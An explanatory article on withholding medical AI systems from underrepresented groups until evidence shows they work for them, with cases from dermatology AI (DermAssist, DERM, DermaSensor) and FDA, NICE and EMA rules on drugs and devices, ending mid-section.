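# Gating AI deployment on evidence of performance for underrepresented groups

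## What does it mean to gate deployment on evidence for a group?

Developers usually judge an AI system by its average performance over everyone in a test set. That average can be high even if the system works badly for people who were scarce in the data, or if nobody has measured how well it works for them. One way to address this is to gate deployment on evidence, which means withholding release to a group until stated evidence shows that the system works for that group. A group is a set of intended users or patients who share a trait such as age, sex, skin tone, language or disability. It is underrepresented when the training or test data contain too few of its members to estimate the system's performance for them well. Most experience with such rules comes from medicine, where regulators have long had to decide what to do about patients who were missing from trials.

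DermAssist, a skin app from Google, is a well-documented case of how few those members can be. A user takes three phone photos of a rash or mole, answers some questions, and gets a list of possible matches drawn from 288 conditions (Google, *Using AI to help find answers to common skin conditions*, 2021). The research behind the app looked strong on average. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (Way, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports a test on 963 cases, in which the system's first guess was right 66% of the time, against 63% for dermatologists and 44% for primary care physicians.

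The counts by skin tone look very different. Dermatologists commonly classify skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the palest, to type VI, the darkest. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, report that only 46 of the 16,530 samples used to train the model came from type VI skin. Only one of the 4,146 validation samples, which developers hold back to check a trained model, came from type VI skin. The model covered 26 conditions, so it had on average fewer than two type VI training samples per condition, and nearly every condition had no type VI validation sample.

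Google told Vice for its article *Google's New Dermatology App Wasn't Designed for People With Darker Skin* that it had since added data from thousands of people and millions of curated images. That may well have fixed the problem, but Vandersluis and Savulescu found no prospective clinical trial of the app and no public information on how it performed in real use. So outsiders cannot tell whether DermAssist worked badly on type VI skin, only that the validation data Vandersluis and Savulescu describe could not have revealed it.

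### Reading a group's results

A skin cancer test can fail a group in two ways, and a single accuracy figure does not separate them. It can miss people who have cancer (false negatives), or it can flag people who don't (false positives), who then get a fright, an urgent appointment and perhaps an unnecessary biopsy. The test's sensitivity is the share of people with cancer whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without cancer whom it clears. Developers can usually raise one and lower the other by changing the score at which the test flags someone.

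A real example is DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), an AI system from Skin Analytics that sorts photographs of suspicious skin lesions. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on what to adopt, reviewed the evidence on DERM in 2025. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) includes a study in which DERM had a sensitivity of 96.0% and a specificity of 45.0%, compared with 93.8% and 77.4% for dermatologists who saw the patient in person. DERM missed about as few cancers as the dermatologists did, but referred far more people who did not have cancer.

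A second study found that DERM had a sensitivity of 94.0% (95% confidence interval 84.7% to 98.1%), compared with 97.0% (88.7% to 99.5%) for dermatologists working from photographs. A confidence interval is roughly the range of true values that are plausible given the data, and it narrows as the number of cases grows. Because the two intervals overlap, NICE's committee saw no evidence that DERM was less sensitive, but it noted that the study had not tested whether the two were equivalent.

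Now the trouble with averages. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 97% of people with cancer belong to a well-represented majority, in whom a system detects 96% of cases, and the other 3% belong to a group in whom it detects 60%. Overall sensitivity is then

0.97 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.60 = 0.949

or 94.9%, barely a point below the majority's own figure. In 1,000 people with cancer, the system misses about 39 of the 970 in the majority and 12 of the 30 in the smaller group. That group makes up 3% of the patients and almost a quarter of the missed cancers.

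A smaller group changes the overall figure even less. People from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for under 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses in the UK, according to stakeholders whom NICE consulted. If the group's share is 0.5%, the same calculation gives an overall sensitivity of 95.8%, a drop of 0.2 points, which is well within either of the confidence intervals above. To find the failure, someone has to analyze the group's results separately, and with so few cases the estimate will also have a wide confidence interval.

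### Known failure and missing evidence

A developer who examines a group's results separately may find evidence that the system fails the group. More often, the developer finds too little evidence to draw any conclusion, which is what "thin evidence" means here. People frequently confuse thin evidence with evidence of failure, but the two call for different responses.

Some models trained mostly on adult chest X-rays are known to fail on children. Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, trained models on four collections of mostly adult X-rays to recognize cardiomegaly, an abnormally large heart. They then ran the models on X-rays of healthy children aged ten and under from a hospital in Vietnam. Because the children were healthy, every positive result was false, and false positives were more frequent the younger the child (the correlation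 between age and false-positive rate was −0.93). The likely reason is that a small child's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's does, so a heart that is normal for the child's age looks enlarged by adult standards. Matching the contrast of the images did not fix the problem. The experiment could not measure how many genuine cases the models would miss, since none of the children was ill, but the false positives are enough to show that these models should not be used to screen toddlers as they stand. The remedy is to retrain them on children's images or set a different cut-off by age, and not to use them on children until then.

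The evidence for DERM on darker skin is thin. NICE considered company data in which DERM missed no cancers in people with Fitzpatrick types V and VI, but few such people have been studied. Of the two studies with the sensitivity figures above, one included nobody with black skin and in the other the share was 1%. According to a draft of NICE's guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, people with black or brown skin made up around 3% of all the data. Finding no missed cancers in a small sample proves little because, by the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* explains, an event that never occurs in *n* cases may still have a true rate as high as 3/*n*. A system that caught 30 cancers out of 30 might therefore still miss one in ten.

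Skin Analytics, in *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, tells hospitals that there is no evidence to suggest DERM underperforms on black or brown skin, and adds that there is less data. Both statements are accurate, but the first would also be accurate for a system that nobody had tried on black or brown skin. *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions* describes the same problem in another field, where trials found no significant effect and readers could not tell whether the treatment was useless or the trial was uninformative. Thin evidence is a reason to collect more data and to decide who carries the risk in the meantime.

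In skin-cancer AI, evidence for underrepresented groups is usually thin. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of 37 earlier reviews, cites one that examined 114 studies and found only one that reported performance across all skin types. Another review identified 22 studies in which at least a tenth of the training data came from people of color, but none of them reported results by Fitzpatrick skin type. Evidence that a model works for a group requires testing it on that group and publishing the results, even if the group was included in the training data.

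### Which groups, and why the data lack them

The clearest numbers are for children. Erdman and colleagues reviewed 180 public collections of medical images and could determine patients' ages in 117 of them. Children were 4,558 of 489,743 patients, or just under 1%, but accounted for 4% of imaging examinations across seven US healthcare systems. Some of the gap is deliberate, since the UK Biobank, a large research database, enrolls only adults. Carelessness also contributes to the gap, as sixteen of the collections reused images from older public ones, and eight of those sixteen dropped ages that the original data had included.

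People with darker skin are scarce in dermatology data for two reasons that are hard to separate. Melanoma, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers, is about 30 times rarer in them than in light-skinned people, so there are fewer cases to photograph. Vandersluis and Savulescu add that dark-skinned patients generally have less access to health care, trust it less and take part in research less often, partly because of abuses such as the Tuskegee experiments, in which US researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated. The distinction matters for a gate because money and effort can correct poor recruitment fairly quickly, but they can't produce more cases of a disease that is rare in the group.

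For people with rare conditions, or with common conditions that are rare in people like them, the difficulty is that there are few cases. For example, one man gets breast cancer for every hundred women who do, and the trials include few men. A developer cannot simply extrapolate from women's records, because men's hormones differ and the disease presents somewhat differently in them.

Pregnant women are missing mostly because researchers exclude them for fear of harming the fetus. Studies often exclude older people through upper age limits, or by barring anyone who has a second illness or takes many medicines, as most people do at eighty. Disabled people may be unable to reach a study site or use its equipment, and many datasets have no field for disability, so even those who took part can't be identified in the data. Disability is also a very broad category, so a speech recognizer's results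 for blind users don't predict its results for people who stammer.

Speakers of less-used languages have less text and recorded speech online for a model to learn from, and testing in their languages takes extra work. *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (Sayres and Liu, 2026) describes how Google researchers tried a skin app on 110 members of a Californian health plan, who between them spoke four main languages. The team translated the app into each language and had fluent speakers available, but there were still fewer than 30 people per language on average. The problem is greatest for general-purpose models, such as large language models, which developers sell without one fixed use or user population, so almost any group may be among the users.

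How a developer defines a group can change the result. Google showed Vice slides in which its skin system was 87.9% accurate for Black patients, the highest figure for any ethnicity. But the data came from a study that included no type VI skin, the darkest on the Fitzpatrick scale. The figure for Black patients was therefore no evidence of how the system performs on the darkest skin, even though skin tone is the trait that affects the photograph. The Fitzpatrick scale is itself imprecise, and clinical experts advised NICE that studies should measure skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which gauges pigment from reflected light.

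### Four ways to respond

Defining a gate requires naming the group, specifying what evidence will count, and setting a threshold, the level of performance that the group's results must reach. The threshold usually refers to a comparator, meaning what the group would have if the system were not deployed. For DERM, NICE used two comparators, dermatologists reviewing photographs remotely and dermatologists seeing patients in person.

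Vandersluis and Savulescu distinguish three things a developer can do when a system works well for most people and badly or unpredictably for some, and ask which is fair. Under delayed deployment, the developer releases the system to nobody until it works well for every group, so the well-represented majority goes without a benefit it could already have had. Under expedited deployment, the developer releases the system to everybody once it works well for most people, and the underrepresented group suffers from wrong results. Judging by the published counts, the release of DermAssist to people of all skin tones in Europe looks like expedited deployment.

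Selective deployment means releasing a system only to the groups for which it has been shown to work. The other groups go without the benefit, possibly for a long time. Researchers at the University of Cambridge did this with a tool that predicts how breast cancer patients will fare under different treatments. They built it on the records of almost a million women and offered it only for women. When nobody can sort people into groups beforehand, a developer can try abstention instead, which means the software gives no answer or refers the case to a person when an input looks unlike its training data or its confidence is low.

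Regulators and health services also use a fourth response, conditional deployment. A group gets the system on incomplete evidence, with a warning, and the developer has a binding duty to collect the rest. The warning normally goes in the labeling, the official information supplied with a product. The developer often meets its duty through a postmarket study, carried out after the product is on sale. The group bears a risk of unknown size while the data come in, and the developer and the health service pay for the safeguards and the study.

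DERM is a working example. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, NICE's committee at first recommended more research. That would have meant delay, but the final guidance allows NHS services to use the system for three years while Skin Analytics gathers evidence. If DERM judges a lesion benign, it may discharge most patients from the urgent cancer pathway on its own, but a health professional must also review the case if the patient has black or brown skin. The arrangement is a hybrid, since the software assesses everyone but acts alone only for some. NICE left these recommendations unchanged when it last reviewed the guidance in March 2026.

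This differs from expedited deployment with a caveat in how strongly it requires the evidence. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) classes accuracy on skin types V and VI as essential evidence, without which the committee cannot recommend DERM for routine use after the three years. NICE checks progress every year and may withdraw the guidance early if data collection falls behind or looks unlikely to answer the question.

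## What do drug regulators do when evidence about a group is thin?

A new drug's trials almost never include every kind of patient who will take it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seldom refuses a drug for that reason alone. It usually approves the drug and deals with the missing group separately, sometimes with only a sentence in the labeling and sometimes by legally requiring the company to carry out a study. These measures bind the company but not doctors, who may prescribe an approved drug to anyone. Prescribing outside the approved use, known as "off-label" prescribing, is common.

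### From a label statement to a refusal

The weakest measure is a standard statement on the drug's label that evidence is lacking. FDA regulations require US prescription drug labels to have a section on children and another on older people, and they set the wording for gaps in the evidence. If nobody has adequately studied a drug in children, its label carries the statement "Safety and effectiveness in pediatric patients have not been established." If the trials included too few people aged 65 and over to tell whether they respond differently from younger adults, the company must state that on the label, usually with advice to choose the dose cautiously.

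Doctors can easily misread the phrase "not established" on a drug label. It can mean that there is little evidence about the drug in children, but it can also appear when a company ran trials in children and the drug didn't help them. In the second case, the label should go on to describe those trials, but a doctor who reads only the first sentence can't tell whether the drug was untested or didn't work.

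A stronger measure is to leave the group out of the drug's indication, the use for which the FDA approves it. The company may not promote the drug outside its indication, and insurers may decline to pay for such use. This is the closest equivalent in drug regulation to selective deployment, although doctors can still prescribe the drug to the excluded group.

Neither measure produces new evidence. To get some, the FDA can agree on a postmarketing commitment, in which the company promises in writing to carry out a study after approval. A company that neglects a commitment mostly risks damage to its reputation. The FDA can also impose a postmarketing requirement, which is a legal duty with a timetable, and can fine a company that neglects it.

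Accelerated approval goes further, because keeping the approval depends on a later study. The FDA uses it for serious diseases when a drug shows an early sign of benefit, such as shrinking a tumor, before anyone knows whether patients live longer or feel better. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the company doesn't pursue it diligently. Since the end of 2022, the FDA has also been able to require that the trial be under way before approval. The doubt is usually about whether the drug helps patients at all, rather than whether it helps one group. But the FDA's *Postmarketing Approaches to Obtain Data on Populations Underrepresented in Clinical Trials* (2023), a draft guidance document for drug companies, adds that the confirmatory trial should represent the diversity of the patients expected to take the drug.

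Finally, the FDA can refuse to approve a drug. It did so in March 2022 with sintilimab, a lung cancer drug that Eli Lilly and the Chinese company Innovent had tested in a trial run only in China. The FDA's outside advisers had voted 14 to 1 that the companies should first run a trial whose results would apply to US patients. Thin evidence about Americans was only part of the objection. The trial had compared the drug with chemotherapy alone, which was no longer standard treatment in the US, and American patients already had similar drugs, which made refusal much less harmful than it would be for patients without a good alternative.

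### When the FDA can demand a study

The FDA cannot require a study simply because it would like to know more. According to the 2023 draft, it must first find that its routine monitoring will not be enough. That monitoring consists of reports of side effects and a system that searches existing health data for signs of harm. The study must then serve one of these purposes:

- to assess a known serious risk of the drug
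- to assess a signal of serious risk, meaning an early hint of one in the data
- to identify an unexpected serious risk, when available data indicate that there could be one.

To require a clinical trial, in which the investigators decide who gets the drug, the FDA must also find that a less demanding study would not be enough.

A drug that works less well in one group can meet this test, because the law counts a failure of the drug's expected action as a possible serious risk. The FDA gives the example of a genetic mutation that is more common in patients of a particular race. If data suggest that the drug may work poorly enough to endanger people with the mutation, the FDA can require a study of them. It can also require a study of older patients if side effects look more frequent among them but the main trial included too few of them to be sure.

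A lack of data meets none of these conditions. When the FDA knows only that a group was missing from the trials, its option under the draft is a postmarketing commitment, which needs the company's agreement. Most signals come from people who have taken the drug, so a group left out of the trials is the least likely to produce one. If a company enrolls 50 people over 80 and three of them faint, the FDA may have grounds to require a study, but it would not get those grounds from a competitor that enrolled nobody over 80. The FDA can sometimes use indirect evidence instead, such as how the body breaks the drug down, but the rule still gives companies an incentive not to look for problems. A gate that let AI systems through unless somebody had found a problem would have the same flaw.

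The FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in February 2026. But statute limits the agency's power to require studies whether or not it finalizes the guidance.

The draft allows several study designs. The simplest is a single-arm trial, in which every participant takes the drug and the company compares the results with a rate from past patients. If, say, 30% of past patients responded to treatment, the company might have to show at least a 90% probability that the response rate in the new group is higher. Such trials are often small, so a company may "borrow" patients by adding, for example, 20 members of the group from the trials before approval to the 40 in the new trial. This helps only if the earlier patients were similar to the new ones and received similar care.

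A company planning a randomized trial can enroll extra members of the group. It can also keep a separate cohort open after the main trial has filled, or delay enrolling the people at highest risk of side effects until the main results are in. Health records, patient registries and pooled results from several trials are also acceptable if they contain enough members of the group and record what the study needs to measure.

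All of these designs share the drawback that people in the group will be taking the drug before the studies are finished. The law firm King & Spalding makes this objection in *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025), which describes postmarket studies as the FDA's default response to possible differences between groups.

### Descovy: a group left out, then studied

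Descovy is a daily pill from Gilead Sciences that combines two antiviral drugs. Doctors were already using it to treat HIV when Gilead applied in April 2019 to sell it for pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), taking medicine to avoid catching HIV. Gilead asked for approval to cover all at-risk adults, and at-risk adolescents weighing at least 35 kg.

The evidence came from the DISCOVER trial, which compared Descovy with Truvada, Gilead's older PrEP pill. Colorlines reported that the trial had enrolled 5,313 men and 74 transgender women, all of whom had sex with men, and no cisgender women or transgender men. POZ, a magazine about HIV, reported that Gilead asked the FDA to accept data on how the body absorbs and distributes the drug in place of the missing trial evidence.

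The FDA's advisory committee voted 16 to 2 in favor of approving F/TAF (Descovy) for PrEP in men and transgender women, but 10 to 8 against approving it for cisgender women (Collins, 2019, *US approves F/TAF for PrEP (Descovy)*). Some advocates told the committee that leaving women off the label could put them at greater risk. Women made up 19% of new US HIV diagnoses in 2017 but less than 7% of PrEP users, according to figures cited by BioPharma Dive. Committee members were frustrated that Gilead had brought them no trial data on women.

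FDA reviewers Miele and Carter (2019), in *Clinical Review and Summary CDTL*, recommended approval "excluding those at risk from receptive vaginal sex", and the agency followed their advice in October 2019. The FDA explained that nobody had evaluated the drug's effectiveness in this population. It did extrapolate to men who have insertive vaginal sex, although most of the men in DISCOVER had sex with men. The exclusion did not leave the group without protection, because the FDA had approved Truvada for PrEP in 2012.

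The FDA gave Gilead until December 2024 to complete a trial that included cisgender women. Colorlines reported plans for at least 1,500 participants in southern Africa. In December 2019, Gilead (2019) announced that it had agreed on the trial's framework with the FDA. Screening began in August 2021, and the trial grew to more than 5,300 sexually active girls and women aged 16 to 25 in South Africa and Uganda. Gilead randomly assigned them to Descovy, Truvada or lenacapavir, a new drug injected every six months.

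Giving some participants only a placebo would have been unethical, because guidelines already recommended Truvada. The researchers instead estimated how often similar women caught HIV without PrEP. They tested 8,094 women at screening, before random assignment, and used a laboratory test to identify recent infections. The results came in mid-2024, nearly five years after Descovy's approval and before the deadline.

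| | Women | New infections | Infections per 100 person-years (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate without PrEP | 8,094 | – | 2.41 (1.82 to 3.19) |
| Descovy | 2,136 | 39 | 2.02 (1.44 to 2.76) |
| Truvada | 1,068 | 16 | 1.69 (0.96 to 2.74) |
| Lenacapavir | 2,134 | 0 | 0 (0 to 0.19) |

Women assigned to Descovy caught HIV at 0.84 times the estimated rate without PrEP. The confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.28, or from a 45% reduction to a 28% increase, so the trial did not show that Descovy protected them.

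The main reason seems to be that most of them did not take the pills regularly. Blood samples from a random tenth of the participants showed that most women assigned either pill took fewer than two tablets a week, and use fell over time. When the researchers compared infected women with similar uninfected ones, the odds of infection were 89% lower among those who took at least two tablets a week. This is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison, because women who take pills regularly may differ in other ways. Still, it suggests that Descovy works in women who take it.

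This bears on Gilead's 2019 request. Data on how a drug moves through the body can show what happens if women swallow the tablets, but not whether they will, so the FDA was right in that respect to want a trial. However, the trial does not show that the exclusion spared women a worse drug, because Truvada, which they could already get, did not do clearly better. The greatest benefit came from the third arm, which tested lenacapavir. The FDA approved it for PrEP in June 2025, for women as well as men.

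### Carrying evidence over from one group to another

US law goes furthest in requiring evidence about children. Under the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003, a company that seeks approval for a new drug, or a new use of one, must normally also study it in children if children get the disease. The FDA does not need a sign of harm before requiring the study, so companies gain nothing by not looking for one. The agency can waive the requirement if a study would be impossible or the drug would be of little use to children, and it often defers the study until after the drug is approved for adults. The Act exempts most drugs for rare diseases. A companion law offers six months' extra protection from competition to companies that carry out pediatric studies at the FDA's request.

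If the disease and the drug's effects are similar enough in adults and children, the FDA can extrapolate the benefit from adult trials and ask only for studies of dose and safety in children. It still has to extrapolate separately for different ages and weights, because small children process many drugs differently. For example, according to an FDA review, Gilead had to apply separately to extend its approval for Descovy as an HIV treatment from children weighing at least 25 kg to those aged two and over weighing at least 14 kg.

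Regulators apply similar reasoning across countries and ethnic groups through bridging studies. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree on common technical rules, adopted its E5 guideline on the subject in 1998. A regulator that receives foreign trials asks whether the drug is likely to behave differently in its own population, whether for intrinsic reasons, such as genetics or metabolism, or extrinsic ones, such as diet and medical practice. If a difference looks unlikely, the regulator may accept the foreign trials as they are. If it looks possible, the company runs a smaller bridging study locally, often measuring the drug's effects at several doses. If the results match the foreign ones, the regulator can rely on the original trials. If they differ consistently, a change in dose may be enough.

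A small study can give regulators enough evidence to adjust a dose for one group without repeating the large trials. When researchers measured levels of the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin in the blood, they found roughly twice as much in people of Asian ancestry as in white people who took the same dose. The US label therefore recommends a starting dose of 5 mg for Asian patients.

Bridging depends on knowing which measurement predicts a drug's effects. For rosuvastatin, the level in the blood predicts the risk of side effects well. For PrEP in women, nobody had established what level of the drug, in which tissue, prevents infection. AI developers are more often in a position like the one with PrEP. They can measure how dark a patient's skin is or how small a child's chest is, but they usually can't predict from that measurement alone how much accuracy a model will lose.

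### How often the missing evidence arrives

Companies have a mixed record of completing postapproval studies. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) followed up 614 studies from 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, companies had completed just over half of them and had not started one fifth of them. Some of the unstarted studies were not late, because the FDA sometimes sets distant deadlines.

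Results for children were worse. In *Completion Rate and Reporting of Mandatory Pediatric Postmarketing Studies Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act*, Hwang, Orenstein and colleagues (2019) examined 222 studies that the FDA had required for drugs and new uses approved from 2007 to 2014. Companies had completed 34% of them by the end of 2017. After a median of almost seven years, only 41% of the 114 drugs and new uses had any information on children's dosing, safety or benefit in their labels. Even a legal requirement was not enough to get these data into most labels in that time, though children are a hard group to study.

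Confirmatory trials also run late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted since 1992 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. About a third of the 104 had passed their planned completion date. The FDA did not gain the power to require an earlier start until after that report.

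Meanwhile, doctors prescribe drugs to children without the evidence. Shah, Hall and colleagues (2007) found in *Off-label Drug Use in Hospitalized Children* that 79% of children in 31 US hospitals received at least one drug that was not approved for their age. The rate is lower in doctors' offices, where Hoon, Taylor and colleagues (2019) found in *Trends in Off-Label Drug Use in Ambulatory Settings* that doctors ordered off-label drugs at 18.5% of children's visits between 2006 and 2015. These drugs usually lacked approval for the child's condition rather than the child's age.

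An exclusion in a drug's label is a weak gate because doctors can still prescribe the drug off-label. Doing so can be reasonable, since a child with a serious illness may have no approved alternative. Software could enforce an exclusion more strictly, for instance by refusing to run for a patient outside the approved ages, but that would also prevent doctors from making exceptions.

### The stalled requirement for diversity action plans

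The measures so far deal with gaps in evidence after trials have created them, but Congress has also tried to prevent these gaps. Wicks and Javitt (2025), in *Clinical Research Representation*, trace this effort to 1993, when a law directed the National Institutes of Health to include women and minorities in the research it funds. In the same period, the FDA dropped its policy of excluding women who could become pregnant from early drug trials.

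The most ambitious step was the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of December 2022, which requires companies to submit a diversity action plan for the main trials of a drug and for certain device studies. The plan sets enrollment goals by race, ethnicity, sex and age group, gives the reasons for them and explains how the company will meet them. This requirement is weaker than a gate because the Act does not make approval depend on reaching the goals. It also applies only to studies that start enrolling at least 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance, which the FDA has never done.

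The FDA published its draft guidance, *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024), in June 2024, nearly six months late by Citeline's count. It removed the draft from its website in January 2025, soon after President Trump signed orders against federal diversity programs and what the orders called gender ideology. That same month, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then the nominee for health secretary, told senators he would finalize the guidance, according to DiAngelo's *Status check* (2025).

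On February 11, a federal court ordered the health agencies to restore deleted pages, and the draft was back online the next day, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA begins restoring some documents following court order*. Wicks and Javitt noted that it seemed to be gone again by June 10. The legal deadline for a final version, June 26, 2025, passed without one. In early July, Sutter (2025) reported in *Clinical Trial Diversity Action Plan Guidance Must Return To US FDA Website* that another court ruling required the draft to be put back online.

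Nothing has formally replaced it. In August 2026 the FDA still listed the 2024 text as a draft, below a notice in which the administration disowned any "gender ideology" on the page. In December 2025 the agency finalized *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials*, which revises a separate guidance document from 2020. It recommends that companies enroll people who resemble the drug's likely users, including older people and those with disabilities or several illnesses, but it does not require a plan.

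King & Spalding regard the earlier diversity documents as obsolete. That fairly describes FDA policy, but the 2022 Act remains law, and a final guidance document would still start the 180-day period. DecenTrialz, a company that recruits trial participants, reports in *FDA Diversity Action Plan in 2026* (2026) that some lawmakers asked the FDA in July 2026 to implement the Act. It also reports that companies voluntarily submitted several hundred plans in fiscal years 2023 and 2024.

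King & Spalding also point out that the December 2025 guidance encourages companies to look for differences between groups but does not explain how the FDA will decide whether a difference is real or due to chance. Better enrollment would not solve this problem.

### How Europe differs

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which advises the European Commission on drug approvals, uses much the same measures but can apply some of them earlier. Since 2007, EU law has required a company to agree a plan for pediatric studies with the EMA and to submit the results with its application for approval in adults, unless the agency grants a waiver or a deferral. The EMA does not begin reviewing an application that lacks the results, a waiver or a deferral. The EU rule also covers drugs for rare diseases, most of which the US law exempts.

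Europe's nearest equivalent to accelerated approval is conditional marketing authorization, for drugs that address an unmet medical need. It lasts one year and can be renewed, and at each renewal the EMA checks whether the company is meeting its obligation to supply the missing data. An American accelerated approval has no expiry date, so the FDA has to start proceedings to end one.

EU and US regulators differ most in what they can require when evidence is thin. Under EU rules from 2014, regulators can require a study of a drug's efficacy after approval if it is still uncertain how well the drug works in certain subpopulations. They do not have to show a serious risk first. For the same drug, European regulators could therefore require a study that the FDA could only ask the company to do voluntarily.

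## How do device regulators handle it, and what have they asked of AI devices?

The FDA also regulates medical devices, including much of the software that detects disease or guides treatment. It has more power to demand evidence about particular groups for devices than for drugs. It can write such demands into the rules for a whole type of device and require a study after release without first finding a sign of harm. In March 2026 it did both for one type of skin-cancer software, but under those rules a device can still reach a group without good evidence that it works for them.

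The FDA requires more evidence from companies for types of device it considers riskier. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, only have to meet the general requirements that apply to all devices. Class II devices must also meet "special controls", which the FDA writes for each type. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding review.

Most AI devices are in class II and reach the US market through a "510(k)" notification, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A gap in the evidence can therefore pass from one device to the next. If nobody tested the older device on dark skin, equivalence to it does little to show that the new one works on dark skin. When no similar device exists and the risk is low to moderate, a company can request a De Novo classification. The FDA then creates a new device type with its own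 special controls, and later products of that type can use the 510(k) route.

### The March 2026 order on skin-cancer software

In *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), the FDA moved a type of skin lesion analyzer from class III to class II, with effect from April 24, 2026. These devices are for dermatologists and other doctors trained in skin cancer, who have already found a suspicious lesion and want more information about it. The FDA had approved two of them: MelaFind in 2011, which takes images at several wavelengths of light, and Nevisense in 2017, which measures how the skin resists a weak electric current. New devices of this type no longer need premarket approval, but they must meet special controls. Several of these bear on underrepresented groups:

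- Doctors who use the device must assess lesions more accurately than doctors who don't, in the patient population for which the company intends it.
- The device must detect at least 90% of lesions that are likely to spread, such as melanomas, or the company must give a clinical justification for a lower figure.
- The company must test the device on a representative range of patients by age, body site, skin type and other relevant factors, and analyze the results by subgroup.
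- The label must give the device's performance for every clinically relevant subgroup and describe the patients whose data the company used to develop the algorithm. It must also name any groups for whom the device may not work as expected or for whom nobody has validated it.
- After release, the company must collect data showing that the device performs as intended, unless the FDA decides that the earlier data are enough.

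The 90% requirement applies to the device's overall performance. A company must report results for each subgroup, but the FDA didn't set a minimum for each group or limit the gap between groups. A device could therefore detect 95% of melanomas overall but far fewer in people with dark skin, and still meet the requirement. The FDA might object to such a result during its review, but the order doesn't require it to.

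It is also unclear whether the 90% applies to the observed sensitivity or to the lower end of its confidence interval. One commenter asked the FDA to require that the lower end be above 90%, but the final text only requires testing to "demonstrate at least 90% sensitivity". The difference matters when there are few cases. If a device detects 37 of 41 melanomas, its observed sensitivity is 90.2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 97%.

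The labeling requirement is not a gate, because a company may sell the device for use on a group without validating it for them, as long as the label says which group that is. Doctors at least get a clear statement, which they often lack for drugs. A company could also avoid testing the device on some groups by defining its intended population narrowly, for example by leaving out the darkest skin types. That would be selective deployment, though dermatologists could still use the device off-label.

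In public comments on the proposal, some commenters wanted these devices to be effective on darker skin, others preferred to phase in the skin types over time, and one suggested that labeling could limit the risk to underrepresented groups. The FDA's rules combine elements of all these positions by requiring testing across skin types, using the label to disclose gaps, and leaving part of the evidence until after release.

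### Would companies still collect the data?

Once a device is on the market, the company has less reason to collect missing data. An advisory panel raised this problem in July 2022, when the FDA asked it about skin lesion analyzers in general. According to minutes published by the FDA (2022), the panel unanimously wanted studies to include patients of all skin types. It was willing to let a device go ahead without complete data, but worried that companies "may lose motivation" to keep collecting data from darker-skinned people. Some members wanted the FDA to require studies after release.

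The worry is reasonable. Melanoma is much rarer in dark skin, so each additional case is expensive to find. Once a device is on sale for everyone, a study in an underrepresented group can also hurt sales if the results are bad, but may add few customers if they are good.

The next day, the panel discussed the move to class II, and most members thought there was too little information to write adequate special controls. The FDA went ahead anyway. It argued that it had learned enough from the two approved devices, published research and its databases of malfunctions and recalls, and that the risk was limited because these devices only assist a trained doctor.

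Its answer to the panel's worry about motivation was to make surveillance after release the default. The FDA also published the timetable it generally expects:

| Step | Expected deadline |
|---|---|
| Company submits a study protocol | 30 days after the FDA clears the device |
| FDA approves the protocol | 90 days after clearance |
| First participant enrolls | 6 months after protocol approval |
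| 20% of participants enrolled | 12 months after protocol approval |
| 50% enrolled | 24 months after protocol approval |
| All enrolled | 36 months after protocol approval |
| Final report | 3 months after the last participant's last follow-up |

A company that only just met each deadline would report about three and a half years after clearance, or later if participants needed follow-up. Until then, doctors would use the device on the group with whatever evidence the company had at the start.

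This is stronger than the FDA's usual position on drugs. It also gives companies a reason to collect data early, because those with enough evidence before release can avoid the later study. But the FDA has not said how much evidence about dark skin is enough. If it waives the study for devices that perform well overall, companies will have little reason to recruit darker-skinned patients before or after release.

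The timetable has weaknesses too. Its deadlines are expectations the FDA stated in its reply to public comments. The regulation itself requires only that a study's protocol include requirements for starting, enrolling and reporting. If a company misses an enrollment milestone, the FDA expects a status report every six months as well as the usual annual report. The enrollment percentages count all participants, so a company could enroll everyone on time but include very few people with dark skin, unless the protocol sets a separate target for them.

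### DermaSensor

Nobody yet knows how the FDA will apply the 2026 order, but the agency has handled a similar device in a similar way. DermaSensor is a handheld device that a doctor touches to a skin lesion. It pulses light into the skin and measures how the light scatters back, and an algorithm then returns either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further". The FDA authorized it in January 2024 through the De Novo route, for use by doctors who are not dermatologists. It therefore falls under a separate regulation from the 2026 order.

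According to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, primary care doctors in the US and Australia scanned 1,579 suspicious lesions on 1,005 patients in the main trial, then biopsied every lesion. The device detected 95.5% of skin cancers, compared with 83.0% for the doctors. But it correctly classified only 20.7% of harmless lesions as harmless, compared with 54.2% for the doctors, so doctors who relied on it would refer many more healthy people to a specialist.

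The results for melanoma were less certain, especially in darker skin. The table also includes a separate study, in which 77 primary care doctors decided from images of lesions whether to refer the patient, then could change their decision after seeing the device's result. Both sets of melanoma figures count severely abnormal moles as melanomas.

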